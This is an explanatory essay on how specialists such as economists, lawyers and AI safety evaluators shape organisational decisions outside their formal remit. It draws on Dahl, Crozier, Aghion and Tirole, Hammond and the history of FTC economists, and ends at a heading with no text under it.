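# How Economists, Lawyers and Safety Evaluators Influence Decisions Beyond Their Remit

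## What influence beyond a remit is and how to detect it

A remit is the set of questions that an organisation has formally assigned to a person or unit to work on or advise about. Lateral influence is the effect that a person or unit has on decisions outside its remit, across the organisation, without the formal right to make them. It often comes from specialists, such as economists in a regulatory agency, lawyers in a company, or safety evaluators at an AI developer. Safety evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, unwanted behaviour or weaknesses, while executives decide what to release.

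Suppose a city transport department has a board that chooses road schemes once a year. Engineers submit about forty proposals, and an analyst is assigned only to estimate their costs. In her first year, the board considers all forty. It finds the estimates useful, so its secretary starts leaving proposals without one off the agenda. The analyst can finish about twenty-five a year. She starts with those that have good data and sends the vague ones back with questions, and some never return. By the third year, engineers call her before drafting anything and drop the schemes she expects to be hard to cost, mostly footbridges and crossings. The board still makes every choice, and its minutes record no disagreement with her. But it now chooses among about twenty-five schemes, nearly all for cars, without ever having decided to narrow its options this way.

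### Staff, line and formal authority

The analyst belongs to what management writers call the staff, the units that advise, check or support. The engineers and the managers above them, up to the board, are the line, which makes and carries out the organisation's main decisions. Staff may work together in a unit of their own profession (a functional organisation) or under the managers of the operating units (a divisional organisation).

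Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) described a formal organisation as a series of offices, each with its own area of competence and responsibility, and he attached authority to the office rather than to the person who holds it. A new board member who knows nothing about roads therefore has the right to vote on road schemes, while the analyst, who may know a great deal about them, does not.

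One traditional reason for keeping specialists in an advisory position is the principle of unity of command. Herbert Simon, who criticised the principle in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), observed that it must mean more than that nobody can obey two contradictory orders, since that is true anyway. He suggested it might mean that no member of an organisation should be placed under more than one superior. If the analyst could order an engineer to redesign a crossing, the engineer would have two bosses, so the analyst advises and the engineer's manager gives the orders.

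The division is less clear in practice. Acquisition Talk's *Staffs set up a hierarchy within a hierarchy* (2019) quotes an older management text, which objects that planning can be separated from doing only if doing never involves discretion. An engineer who decides the width of a pavement is doing some planning, and an analyst who chooses which proposal to cost first is taking on a little of the board's work.

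Some early field evidence comes from George Strauss's 1962 study of purchasing agents, which drew on interviews and questionnaires from 142 agents in different firms. An agent's formal job was to fill the requisitions that engineering and scheduling sent. Ambitious agents also tried, by formal and informal means, to change what those requisitions asked for, and raised their own standing by doing so. Strauss concluded that neither the chain of command nor the idea of staff advice explained how the departments dealt with each other. Because the study relied on the agents' own accounts, it is better evidence of what they attempted than of how often they changed what engineers ordered.

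Pondy (1967), in *Organizational Conflict*, used a bargaining model for conflict between staff and line, as for labour relations and budgeting, and a separate model for conflict between superiors and subordinates. "Lateral" influence can also reach people of higher rank. Yukl (2013), in *Power and Influence in Leadership*, points out that managers in large organisations depend on influence over superiors and peers as well as subordinates. The analyst's habits affect the board, far above her. When an effect like hers amounts to control of the decision, economists call it real authority.

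### Ordinary advice, vetoes and protest

Much of what specialists contribute is within their remit, and some of it decides the outcome. If an analyst reports that a tunnel would cost twice what the engineers expected, and the board drops the tunnel, she has changed the decision by doing her job. *Allocating Power Within Agencies* (2011), by the law professors Elizabeth Magill and Adrian Vermeule, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration seizing an adulterated drug. A field agent develops the facts and carries out the seizure, supervisors guide him, a lawyer advises on the action and defends it in court, and several people help decide whether to appeal if the agency loses. All of them shape the outcome by doing their assigned work.

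An analyst's influence goes beyond her remit when she affects something other than the board's knowledge of costs. She might tell the chairman that footbridges are a poor use of public money, and he might strike one from the list. The order in which she works could have the same effect, even if she never gives an opinion on footbridges.

A formal veto is different from lateral influence. Many organisations require sign-off, an approval or review by a staff unit before a proposal can go to the decision-maker. If the city's rules required the finance office to approve every scheme, its refusal would stop a scheme, but the city would have assigned that power on purpose. Magill and Vermeule separate the official who formally decides from people whose views others must consider or defer to, and from people whose input is an inevitable part of the process. The right to a hearing or to deference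 can come from law, from an agency's rules or from custom. Custom is harder to classify, because a habit such as the secretary's can become something close to a veto that no one granted. A formal veto can also be used for lateral influence. A finance officer who withholds approval of a budget until the engineers move a route he dislikes is using a power he was assigned to settle a question he was not.

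Employees may also change decisions far outside their jobs through public protest, such as writing an open letter, talking to a newspaper or threatening to resign together. Protest works through publicity and the threat of lost labour, so any employee can join on the same terms, whatever their role. Lateral influence instead depends on the specialist's job, including the drafts they write, the estimates they make, the queue of work they manage and the meetings they are invited to. A specialist who privately threatens to quit over a decision is a borderline case, and it is better to describe what happened than to argue about the label.

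### A three-part test

Three questions identify lateral influence in a particular case.

1. What did the organisation assign this person to do?
2. What would the decision have been without them?
3. Did the effect fall outside the assignment?

The first depends mostly on documents, such as a job description, a statute or a letter of appointment. The document's date matters because remits grow. The Journal of Management Studies' *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional* summarises research in 12 Italian hospitals on how quality managers and similar professionals sustain their influence. According to the journal's companion post, *Advice to Organizational Professionals Either Be Astutely Selfless or Serviceably Selfish*, some quality managers built up a mixture of knowledge that executives and senior clinicians wanted, kept it opaque to them, and offered it as a service. Executives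 and clinicians came to see these managers as consultants who went beyond their traditional tasks, and the managers gained autonomy and authority in integrated care. Their advice on integrated care was presumably outside their remit until the hospital accepted the new role.

The second question is the hard one, and it has a well-known formal statement. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". A man who stands on a corner and silently commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although every one of them complies. A policeman who turns traffic that would have gone straight ahead does have power. Dahl expressed the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

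M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability of B's response when A acts, and p₂ is its probability when A does not. Dahl's example is a student who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

The same subtraction measures the analyst's influence. Suppose a footbridge scheme has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the board if she estimates its cost when it arrives, and a 10 per cent chance if she sends it back with questions. Sending it back lowers its chance by 60 percentage points. The figure is the same whether or not she dislikes footbridges. Dahl defined the measure independently of intent, so an analyst can have lateral influence without being ambitious.

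The useful baseline for this comparison is an analyst who does the assigned job and nothing more, because it separates the effect of a cost estimate from the effect of choosing which proposals get one. If the baseline were no analyst at all, the secretary's rule would keep every scheme off the agenda, and the analyst would seem to have caused everything the board did.

The test also concerns decisions rather than opinions, which is a choice among definitions of power. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions, including Dahl's, and found at least four distinct meanings. One of the five, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, measures a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote. It covers only power that comes from the right to vote, so it would miss the analyst. Riker also imagined three people with equal chances of affecting an outcome and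 no chance of affecting one another. Shapley and Shubik's formula gives each of them a third of the power, while Dahl's gives each of them zero power over the others. The analyst may never change any board member's mind about footbridges, but the board's decision still changes when the footbridge option never reaches it.

To answer the third question, a claim about influence has to name the decisions it covers, which Dahl called its scope. He criticised a study of a large Southern city in which the researcher asked leaders to choose ten people from a list of forty to decide a project before the community. The answers produced a neat pyramid of power, but did not show whether the people at the top ran everything or whether some mattered for taxes and others for schools. The claim "The lawyers run this company" has the same defect. It might mean that lawyers settle the wording of contracts,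 which is their job, or that they decide which products the company sells.

### Why agreement between advice and decision proves little

Investigators usually have a list of an adviser's recommendations and a list of decisions, but they seldom see what would have happened without the adviser. A close match between the two lists therefore does not show that the adviser had influence. Suppose that the board approves nine in ten of the schemes an adviser supports and one in ten of those he opposes. An adviser with no influence could produce this 0.8 gap in approval rates if the board would have made the same decisions without him.

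The board may already have held the adviser's view, in which case the advice changed nothing. The adviser may have worked out what the board wanted and recommended it, in which case the board influenced the adviser. Or both may have responded to the same outside pressure, such as a court ruling, a newspaper campaign or a minister's letter.

Dahl met the problem when he tried to rank 34 United States senators by their influence on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. He and two colleagues had no systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so they took each senator's vote as a sign of his earlier position. They then compared how often the Senate passed measures he favoured with how often it passed measures he opposed. The rankings were roughly what observers expected. But Dahl saw that a senator who took no position, guessed how the majority would go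 and voted with it would rank at the top. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, a satellite copies one powerful colleague and gets that colleague's rank. Staff advisers have stronger reasons than senators to behave in both ways, since the person they advise may control their promotion.

Timing helps somewhat in detecting influence. For Dahl, A has power over B only if A acts before B responds and some connection exists between them. He imagined a corporation president whose every new policy is obeyed at once. An inquirer then discovers that the head of sales proposed each policy to him first. This is good reason to investigate the head of sales, but it doesn't prove that he influenced the president, because both men may have read the same sales figures and the head of sales may have reached the same conclusion first.

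Disagreement is equally poor evidence that advisers lacked influence. A minister who overrules her economists may still have chosen a milder rule than she first intended because of what they told her. Influence can also occur without any recommendation to count. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), argued that students of power should examine the matters that never come up for decision as well as those that do. The engineers who stopped proposing footbridges, for example, do not appear in any minutes. Their silence also shows that other people can anticipate an adviser's response, just as she can anticipate theirs. Some specialists also avoid drawing attention to their influence. *In Their Profession's Service* (Daudigeos, 2013) found that the occupational safety and health managers of a multinational construction company used unobtrusive tactics to get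 their way.

Better evidence exists, but it is scarcer. A dated record of the decision-maker's view before the advice came in is very useful, particularly if the view then changed. A comparison with similar decisions that the specialist did not touch, or with the period after a specialist left, is also very useful. Dahl doubted that researchers would often have many observations of what people did before a decision, even for a body as well documented as the Senate. He ended his paper with a dialogue in which an "operationalist" proposes giving up the general concept of power for that reason. The "conceptual" theorist replies that the definition still provides a standard for judging how far a workable measure falls short.

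### Two opposite failures

People worry about staff influence for two opposing reasons. One is that advisers displace the people who are supposed to answer for the decision. According to a text quoted by Acquisition Talk, when an executive follows his staff, "the legal authority is his, but the judgment is that of the staff". Voters or shareholders can then remove the executive without removing the staff who made the judgment. The other is that decision-makers ignore competent advice, so the organisation pays for knowledge it doesn't use. According to the same text, the staff has no reason to exist if operating officers never accept its recommendations.

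Displacement requires that the decision-maker did not see the choice or could not realistically have decided otherwise. The transport board fits this description fairly well, since it does not know which schemes it never received. Showing neglect requires evidence that the advice was competent and relevant but got no real consideration. The rate at which a board agrees with its advisers is not enough to establish either failure. A board may accept every estimate after checking a few and still be in control of its decisions. It may also reject a sound estimate because it values footbridges more than money, which is its right.

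Little is known about how common either failure is. Magill and Vermeule hypothesize that political appointees are more likely to prevail over technocrats and lawyers in agencies whose leaders are close to the President. They add that such questions have received very little systematic empirical study, and that their own support consists of anecdotes and insider testimony. Such anecdotes probably overstate how common both failures are, because people tend to tell them after something has gone wrong.

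## Theories of how staff without authority shape decisions

The transport analyst could not vote on schemes or veto them, but the board chose among the ones that made it through her queue. Sociologists have explained cases like hers by studying factories, hospitals and offices where people of low rank got their way. Economists and political scientists have built models in which people with different information and goals must reach a single decision.

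### Access, uncertainty and replaceability

In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations*, the sociologist David Mechanic (1962) argued that secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates have power because they have access to, and control over, people, information and instrumentalities (roughly, the equipment and resources that others need for their work). The transport board's secretary has some of each. He arranges the chairman's appointments, knows which proposals are waiting, and keeps the agenda.

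Mechanic added personal attributes such as effort, interest, skill and willingness to use power. A chairman who finds agendas dull will leave them to a secretary who doesn't, and the secretary then chooses what the board discusses. He also listed features of the organisation, including long service, a central position and how hard the person is to replace. The list is so long that almost any influential clerk will have something on it, so it is informative only when someone compares clerks who have these advantages with clerks who lack them.

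The French sociologist Michel Crozier's idea was narrower and so easier to test. He began surveying France's state tobacco factories in 1956, according to Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024). Rules there covered almost everything. Seniority determined who got which job, and competitive examinations controlled the rare promotions from one category to another, so a supervisor could neither reward a good worker nor punish a bad one. The main exception was machine breakdowns. Rules could not determine when a machine would stop, and production workers had to wait for maintenance workers to repair it. Each workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers, highly skilled men who had passed difficult trade tests, according to a teaching case from Université Paris-Saclay. They had no formal authority over production, but everyone in the workshop depended on them.

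In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, Crozier concluded that people who control a source of uncertainty have power over those it affects, and that each source gives more power when few others remain. Adding rules can therefore strengthen experts, as long as nobody can reduce the experts' own work to rules. Crozier thought this process reinforced itself, because other employees resent the experts' privileges and press for still more rules and central control, which make the remaining uncertainties more valuable to whoever controls them. Central control also moves decisions up to people with no first-hand knowledge of the problem.

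By contrast, the tobacco factories' lower supervisors had rank, but the rules and the maintenance workers left them little to decide. Most of them took little interest in their work, rarely held strong opinions and had no pride in any part of the job, and only a few fought back.

Crozier's theory also gives a reason why experts may avoid explaining their work. In a later introduction to the book, in the Portuguese edition *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, he wrote that people tend to make themselves indispensable and to keep the basis of their power secret or hard for others to understand. The Italian quality managers who kept their knowledge opaque to executives fit this description. So does a finding from Crozier's earlier study of a Paris postal cheque centre. Musselin reports that the people who made decisions there lacked information that others had no interest in passing on.

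Staff can influence decisions this way without plotting to. Musselin stresses that by "strategy" Crozier meant his own reconstruction of a person's good reasons for their behaviour, and that the person was rarely conscious of it. This fits Dahl's view that power doesn't depend on intent, but it weakens the evidence somewhat, because an observer can find good reasons for almost any behaviour after the fact. Crozier also relied heavily on interviews in two French state organisations, and he acknowledged that his data were specifically French.

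David Hickson and four colleagues at the University of Alberta set out to turn Crozier's idea into something they could measure. Hickson, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a short memoir of the project from 1989, says that it began with a textbook footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, moved attention from powerful individuals to departments, and looked for the sources of power in the division of labour. On their theory, a department gains power from a combination of three things:

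- its capacity to cope with uncertainty
- how hard it is to substitute (nonsubstitutability)
- how central it is to the work of other departments

Together, these conditions give a department control over matters that other departments depend on. The requirement that a department cope with uncertainty, and not just face it, adds to Crozier's account. Everyone in the tobacco workshop faced breakdowns, but only the maintenance workers could end one. The other two conditions explain why coping may not be enough. A city's payroll office is central because it deals with problems that would affect every employee, but it would have little bargaining power if the city could hire a contractor to do the same work next month. The transport analyst is harder to replace, at least until the city hires a second analyst or gives the engineers a table of standard costs.

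The team tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, which they chose because each had the same easily understood departments. Hickson recalled that the results were clear and easy to explain, and he thought the paper succeeded because it put intuitively obvious ideas in a usable form. The theory did less well elsewhere. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version.

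Another question is where these conditions come from. Critics had accused earlier theories of this kind of neglecting how power works inside organisations, and Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the idea of strategic contingencies did not overcome such criticisms. In the transport department, the analyst's centrality explains her later influence, but the secretary's rule about the agenda produced that centrality.

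Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) deals with a slower kind of change. Abbott described professions as competitors for jurisdiction, the problems that a profession successfully claims as its own to define and solve. They make these claims in law, before the public and in the workplace. Suppose the city's engineers see footbridges as a matter of pedestrian safety, while its analysts see them as a question of cost per user. If the analysts' description becomes the normal one, the engineers will have to defend every footbridge in terms of cost, even when no analyst is in the room. The job descriptions may stay the same throughout, or change only after the dispute is settled.

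### A model of real authority

The sociologists explain who is likely to have influence, but not how much control a decision-maker loses or whether she would want it back. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model that answers both questions. In it, a superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she chooses not to if he knows much more than she does and their aims are similar enough.

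The superior and the subordinate can carry out one of at least three projects, which initially look identical, or none. The superior's favourite would give her a profit B, and the subordinate's favourite would give him a private benefit b, such as a better career, a more interesting job or less work. At least one project is bad enough for each of them that neither would choose blindly. Each then spends effort on finding out what the projects are worth. Each learns either everything or nothing, and the probability of learning everything is E for the superior and e for the subordinate.

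If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts, because it is worth something to her on average and the alternative is to do nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which has the probability

(1 − E)e

With E = 0.2 and e = 0.7, this is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the subordinate controls the outcome in 56% of cases even though the superior holds all of the formal authority.

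How much this costs her depends on how well their aims match. Aghion and Tirole use α for the share of B that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project, and β for the share of b that he can expect from hers. Their expected payoffs are

superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E)

subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

where G(E) and g(e) are the costs of finding out. Each person puts in effort up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

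(1 − αe)B = G′(E)

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

The left side of the superior's condition is her gain from being informed. If she is informed, she gets B. If she isn't, there is still a chance e that the subordinate will bring her something worth αB, so becoming informed adds only B − αeB. In the subordinate's condition, his knowledge gets him b only when she is uninformed, because otherwise she picks her own favourite whatever he has found. He therefore has less reason to investigate when she checks more.

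Suppose the superior takes on more departments and has less time for each, so that E falls to 0.1. The subordinate's real authority rises to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 even if he works no harder than before. But he will work harder, because she is now less likely to overrule him, and how much harder depends on his cost of effort. For illustration, the table assumes that each person's marginal cost rises in proportion to their effort, at rates that fit the starting case. Its last column uses a special case from the paper in which only two projects are worth considering and α is the chance that both people prefer the same one.

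| Case | E | e | Subordinate's real authority | Chance that he gets a project she would not have picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, α = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Overload, before he responds | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Overload, after he responds | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Trusted subordinate, α = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

Overload is less damaging than it looks. Before subtracting her own costs, the superior expects 0.48B in the starting case. This falls to about 0.42B when she becomes overloaded and recovers to about 0.45B once the subordinate responds. She also saves effort, so she may end up better or worse off. Aghion and Tirole show that, in their model, an organisation of the best size always has some overload, in the sense that one more subordinate would be a loss if nobody's behaviour changed. The superior would like to promise not to interfere,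 but nobody would believe her unless she was too busy to do it.

The last row shows why a superior checks a trusted subordinate less. In the starting case, becoming informed is worth (1 − 0.5 × 0.7)B, or 0.65B, to her. When α rises to 0.9, it is worth only 0.37B, because his recommendation is usually what she would have chosen. She therefore investigates less, so he investigates more, which further lowers the value of her checking. With the costs assumed here, E settles at about 0.09.

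The trusted subordinate has the most real authority in the table but changes the outcome least, compared with what a fully informed superior would choose. He controls 73 decisions in 100 and steers only about 7 of them away from her preferred project. The less trusted subordinate in the starting case controls 56 and steers 28 away. Someone who counted accepted recommendations would therefore wrongly conclude that the trusted subordinate had more influence on what was chosen. If the subordinates were assigned to find the project that served the superior best, the number of decisions steered away from her preferred project is also the better measure of influence beyond their remit.

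Besides overload, Aghion and Tirole found several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including urgency. In a version of the model where the superior investigates only after a proposal arrives, checking delays the benefits, so she checks less when the opportunity will soon pass. They observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. A subordinate may therefore gain by submitting a proposal late if the superior would dislike it, although the lateness could make her suspicious.

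Rewarding the subordinate for good results also raises his real authority, because he investigates more and his superior worries less about what he will recommend. A superior's reputation for restraint can have the same effect. A superior with many subordinates may decide to overrule them only on important matters, since frequent intervention would discourage all of them. The effect of having several superiors is less certain. If they share the profits equally, each may leave the checking to the others. If they want different things, the subordinate might play them off against each other, but each also has more reason to investigate, and any one might veto his proposal.

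The model also covers secrecy. Suppose the subordinate knows something at the outset that would make the superior's investigation easier. If he tells her, she is more likely to become informed and choose her favourite option, which is worth βb to him. Keeping quiet preserves his chance of real authority, which is worth eb, so he tells her only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.7 and β = 0.5, he keeps it to himself. Crozier found experts guarding their knowledge in workshops, and in the model the same behaviour follows from comparing these two values. The comparison also suggests that the most knowledgeable advisers (those with a high e) have the strongest reason to withhold what they know, unless they trust the superior to make a choice they can accept.

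A superior could hand over the formal right to decide instead. She can then no longer overrule the subordinate when both are informed, so his gain from learning rises from (1 − E)b to (1 − βE)b and he puts in more effort. She puts in less effort and loses more control. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a great deal to the subordinate, and to keep decisions on subjects they already know well. Some organisations use an intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate can act without approval but the superior can stop him later, with great difficulty. In all these cases the superior has openly given the subordinate the right, so using it is not lateral influence.

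An uninformed superior accepts every proposal partly because the model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never harms her. If one of the plausible projects would cause her a loss, and the subordinate had evidence she could verify, she could refuse to approve anything until he ruled that project out. Real superiors often do this by asking for documents. The model also concerns proposals whose value nobody knows in advance. Where everyone knows what wrongdoing looks like, as with embezzlement, more checking improves behaviour without discouraging anyone useful.

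### Reporting lines

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior hears from her subordinate directly. In a large organisation, most advice passes through middle managers, who combine it or drop it. The political scientist Thomas Hammond modelled this in 1986. He argued that an agency's structure affects "which options are to be compared, in what sequence, and by whom", and showed that changing who reports to whom can change what the head of an agency decides, even if every employee keeps the same opinions. *Reorganization of Economists at the FCC* (Ellig, Leighton and McHenry, 2025) uses Hammond's model to explain why the US Federal Communications Commission gathered its economists into one office.

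Hammond's example was the US State Department, which could group its political and economic officers by region or by speciality. The same reasoning applies to lawyers and economists. Suppose an agency is considering whether to require radio and cable companies to publish their prices. It employs one lawyer and one economist for each industry. It can put them in two industry bureaus (a divisional organisation) or in a law office and an economics office (a functional organisation). The head of each unit settles any disputes within it and sends the director one recommendation.

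| Who disagrees | Radio bureau and cable bureau | Law office and economics office |
|---|---|---|
| Radio lawyer and radio economist | Radio bureau chief settles it | Can reach the director |
| Cable lawyer and cable economist | Cable bureau chief settles it | Can reach the director |
| Radio lawyer and cable lawyer | Can reach the director | Head of law settles it |
| Radio economist and cable economist | Can reach the director | Head of economics settles it |

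A dispute reaches the director only if the two unit heads disagree. Suppose that both lawyers want the rule, both economists oppose it, and both bureau chiefs side with the lawyers. With industry bureaus, the director receives two recommendations in favour and no sign that anyone objected. With a law office and an economics office, she receives one recommendation for the rule and one against. The economists have no more authority under the second structure, and may be no more persuasive, but the director knows that there is a case against the rule. Froeb, Pautler and Röller reached a similar conclusion about economists in antitrust agencies.

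The functional arrangement hides other disagreements. If both radio specialists oppose the rule and both cable specialists want it, the two office heads might each side with their cable specialist. The director would then see lawyers and economists in agreement and never learn that both radio specialists opposed the rule. Whether this arrangement is better depends on which disagreements she most needs to hear about.

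In Hammond's account, real authority goes to the middle managers who settle disputes. A bureau chief who overrules an economist has in effect made part of the director's decision, and a unanimous recommendation gives the director little reason to look further, which probably lowers E in the earlier model. The account also differs from Crozier's, in which the maintenance workers had to be the only people who could do a particular task. In Hammond's, an economist may gain or lose influence simply because someone redraws the organisation chart.

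### Seven mechanisms and how to test them

These theories overlap, and a single case may fit several of them, so it is more useful to break them into mechanisms that an investigator could look for separately. For each mechanism, some observation would make it a poor explanation of a particular case.

1. **Supplying the analysis.** The decision-maker depends on what the adviser has found out, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. This is unlikely to explain her decision if a dated note shows that she had made up her mind before the analysis arrived. It is also unlikely if analysts with very different leanings have worked on similar questions and she decided them all in the same way.

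2. **Controlling an uncertainty.** Other people need a problem solved and only the specialist can solve it. Suppose that the tobacco factories had bought machines that never broke down, or had started calling in outside mechanics. If the maintenance workers had kept all their influence for years afterwards, it must have come from somewhere else.

3. **Controlling procedure and time.** The specialist affects the order in which people consider options, or how long they have to consider them. The transport analyst did this by sending vague proposals back. If those proposals had returned later and won approval as often as the rest, her queue would have changed the timing of decisions and nothing more.

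4. **Setting tools and standards.** A specialist writes the manual or the template that other people use. A costing manual that counts the time drivers save but leaves out pedestrians will lower the score of every footbridge, even while its author is on holiday. It has little effect if engineers fill in the forms and the board ignores the scores. A revision of the manual is a good opportunity to find out, since the ranking of schemes should change with it.

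5. **Interpreting outside threats.** Lawyers tell executives what a court might do, and other specialists do the same for regulators or the press. Few executives can check such a warning, so it gives the specialist some control over what seems possible. The mechanism fails as an explanation if the executives later got a second opinion that the danger was small and stayed just as cautious.

6. **Holding ties across units.** Mechanic included access to persons among the sources of power. A specialist who regularly talks to engineers, accountants and the board's secretary hears of proposals early and can find allies before a meeting. To show that the contacts matter, an investigator needs a comparison with equally skilled specialists who lack them. If the isolated ones change just as many decisions, expertise is the better explanation.

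7. **Threatening exit or collective refusal.** People who are hard to replace can bargain with their labour. French civil servants sometimes did so by following every rule to the letter, which slowed the work down and showed managers how much they relied on goodwill. An absence of resignations is not evidence against this mechanism, because an effective threat never has to be carried out. Better evidence against it would be that managers made the same concessions to people whom they could have replaced within a week.

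All seven tests are harder to apply when people anticipate objections. As the engineers stopped proposing footbridges, the analyst had fewer to send back, so her influence would seem to shrink just as it became complete. Aghion and Tirole noted the same problem with counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. A subordinate who expects a refusal will not make the proposal, so a low count may mean either that he has real authority or that he has given up. They suggested other signs of real authority, such as who benefits from the decisions and whose favour other people in the organisation seek. The second sign is promising for studying staff. If engineers with a new scheme telephone the analyst before anyone on the board, they presumably think her view affects the decision.

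### How often any of this happens

Theory can identify the conditions under which an adviser without authority could control a decision, but not how many advisers do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority can take almost any value between zero and one, depending on how likely the principal (E) and the agent (e) are to become informed, and the paper contains no measurements of either. Aghion and Tirole wrote that systematic evidence was hard to come by and that measuring real authority needed much more careful attention than they could give it.

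The fieldwork is little help in estimating how often staff in general influence decisions outside their remit, because the researchers chose their sites for other reasons. Hickson's team wanted breweries and packaging factories with matching departments, which helped them compare one department's power with another's. Crozier's factories had far more rules than most workplaces, so on his own theory the few people who escaped the rules should have had unusual power there. The figure of 0.56 comes from two probabilities picked to make the arithmetic easy.

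## Histories of economists, lawyers and drug reviewers in regulatory agencies

A history can follow one group of specialists for decades and record what happened when its bosses, its position or the law changed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has employed economists since it opened in 1915. Its commissioners vote on which cases to bring, its lawyers investigate and argue them, and its economists now advise both.

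### From writing reports to advising on cases

President Woodrow Wilson first imagined the FTC as a body of experts that would study industries and publish what it found. Congress also gave it the power to bring cases, and according to *A History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics* (Pautler, 2015), casework had overtaken report writing by the mid-1920s. Three economists and three lawyers had once sat on a panel that reviewed cases, but by 1925 the panel was smaller and had no economists. For some decades afterwards, the economists mostly wrote reports, though some helped the lawyers with evidence.

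In the early 1950s most FTC lawyers wanted simple rules about which mergers were illegal. The economists all disagreed with them, and with each other. Some relied mainly on how much of a market a few firms controlled, while Jesse Markham, who directed the economics bureau from 1953 to 1955, wanted to weigh many more factors. The FTC's challenge to a merger by the flour miller Pillsbury tested the broader approach. The case lasted into the early 1960s and ended without a decision, and Pautler thinks the lawyers may have blamed the economists. In 1955, while the case was still going on, the FTC moved its antitrust economists into the legal bureaus, where they worked for the lawyers.

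Willard Mueller became the bureau's director in 1961, on the understanding that it would get those economists back. Under him, economists took over the first screening of mergers, although lawyers could overrule them. Mueller also advised the commissioners when they judged cases, and he often avoided discussing cases with his own staff so that he could keep advising them. But the lawyer who ran the division for other antitrust cases reportedly saw no value in economic analysis, and economists had no influence there. The economists, the agency and the years were the same, so the difference probably came from the lawyers in charge. Pautler concludes that the bureau has no power of its own, and that its influence depends almost entirely on how interested the commissioners and the heads of the legal bureaus are in economics.

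That interest grew after 1969, when a new chairman, Caspar Weinberger, reportedly fired 18 of the FTC's 31 top staff. By the mid-1970s economists had some say in all kinds of antitrust cases through a formal evaluation committee. They had what Pautler calls two hats, because they helped the lawyers build a case and also told the commissioners whether it was worth bringing. An economist could spend months gathering evidence for a case and then recommend against it, and lawyers sometimes reacted by keeping information from the economists.

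Robert Katzmann's *Regulatory Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of the FTC in this period, found that lawyers and economists wanted different cases. Many young lawyers hoped to move to private firms and valued trial experience, so they favoured cases that would reach court soon. Economists cared more about how much consumers stood to gain. Katzmann also found that managers in the legal bureau paid little attention to the economists until the commissioners did. Marc Eisner's *Antitrust and the Triumph of Economics* (1991) described how officials in the 1980s kept recommendations that lacked economic merit from reaching the commissioners.

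Recommending against a weak case is well within the economists' remit. By the 1980s, however, the commissioners were choosing from a list of cases already shortened by economic criteria, much as the transport board chose from the schemes that got through the analyst's queue. Unlike the transport board, the FTC's leaders had set up this filter knowingly, and from 1981 the chairman, James Miller, was himself an economist.

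In the 1970s, several FTC economists used their influence to press for ambitious cases against whole industries rather than to restrain the lawyers. One case accused the makers of breakfast cereals of launching so many brands that newcomers had no room to enter. The economists Michael Glassman and Mike Scherer backed it vigorously, but both main presidential candidates opposed it in 1980 and it eventually collapsed. In another case, against eight oil companies, the economics bureau's director assembled a team of outside experts in 1977, who concluded that the FTC should drop the case. The head of the legal bureau suppressed their report, and the case continued for several more years. The FTC did get a settlement in 1975 that required Xerox to license its patents, so a Department of Justice retrospective is a little too harsh in describing all the FTC's major monopolisation cases as lost or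 abandoned.

The decline in enforcement of the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricts charging different prices to different buyers, may be the clearest example of influence beyond the remit. FTC economists thought that enforcing the act mostly hurt the small firms that Congress had meant to protect. The FTC began to cut back enforcement in the late 1960s and had almost stopped by the mid-1970s. Lawyers who specialised in the act complained to sympathetic congressmen, who held hearings in 1975 on the economists' hostility to it. The economists' remit covered the merits of particular cases, but arguably not whether the agency should keep enforcing a law that Congress had passed. However, the commissioners could have ignored the economists, and Congress let the decline continue after hearing both sides.

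A history like this can show the order of events and, where letters or minutes survive, some of the reasons people gave at the time. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Pautler worked in the bureau from 1978 to 2014, so he had unusual access and perhaps some loyalty. He writes that even an observer who was directly involved can seldom be sure what really happened and can almost never know why. He can name disputes that the economists won, such as one in 1975 over whether the American Gas Association had under-reported gas reserves. They showed that it had also over-reported some, and that the errors followed no pattern. But he finds it hard to judge whether the economists often changed the final decision on a well-developed case. Counts of staff recommendations and votes are a better guide to that.

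### The hypothetical monopolist test

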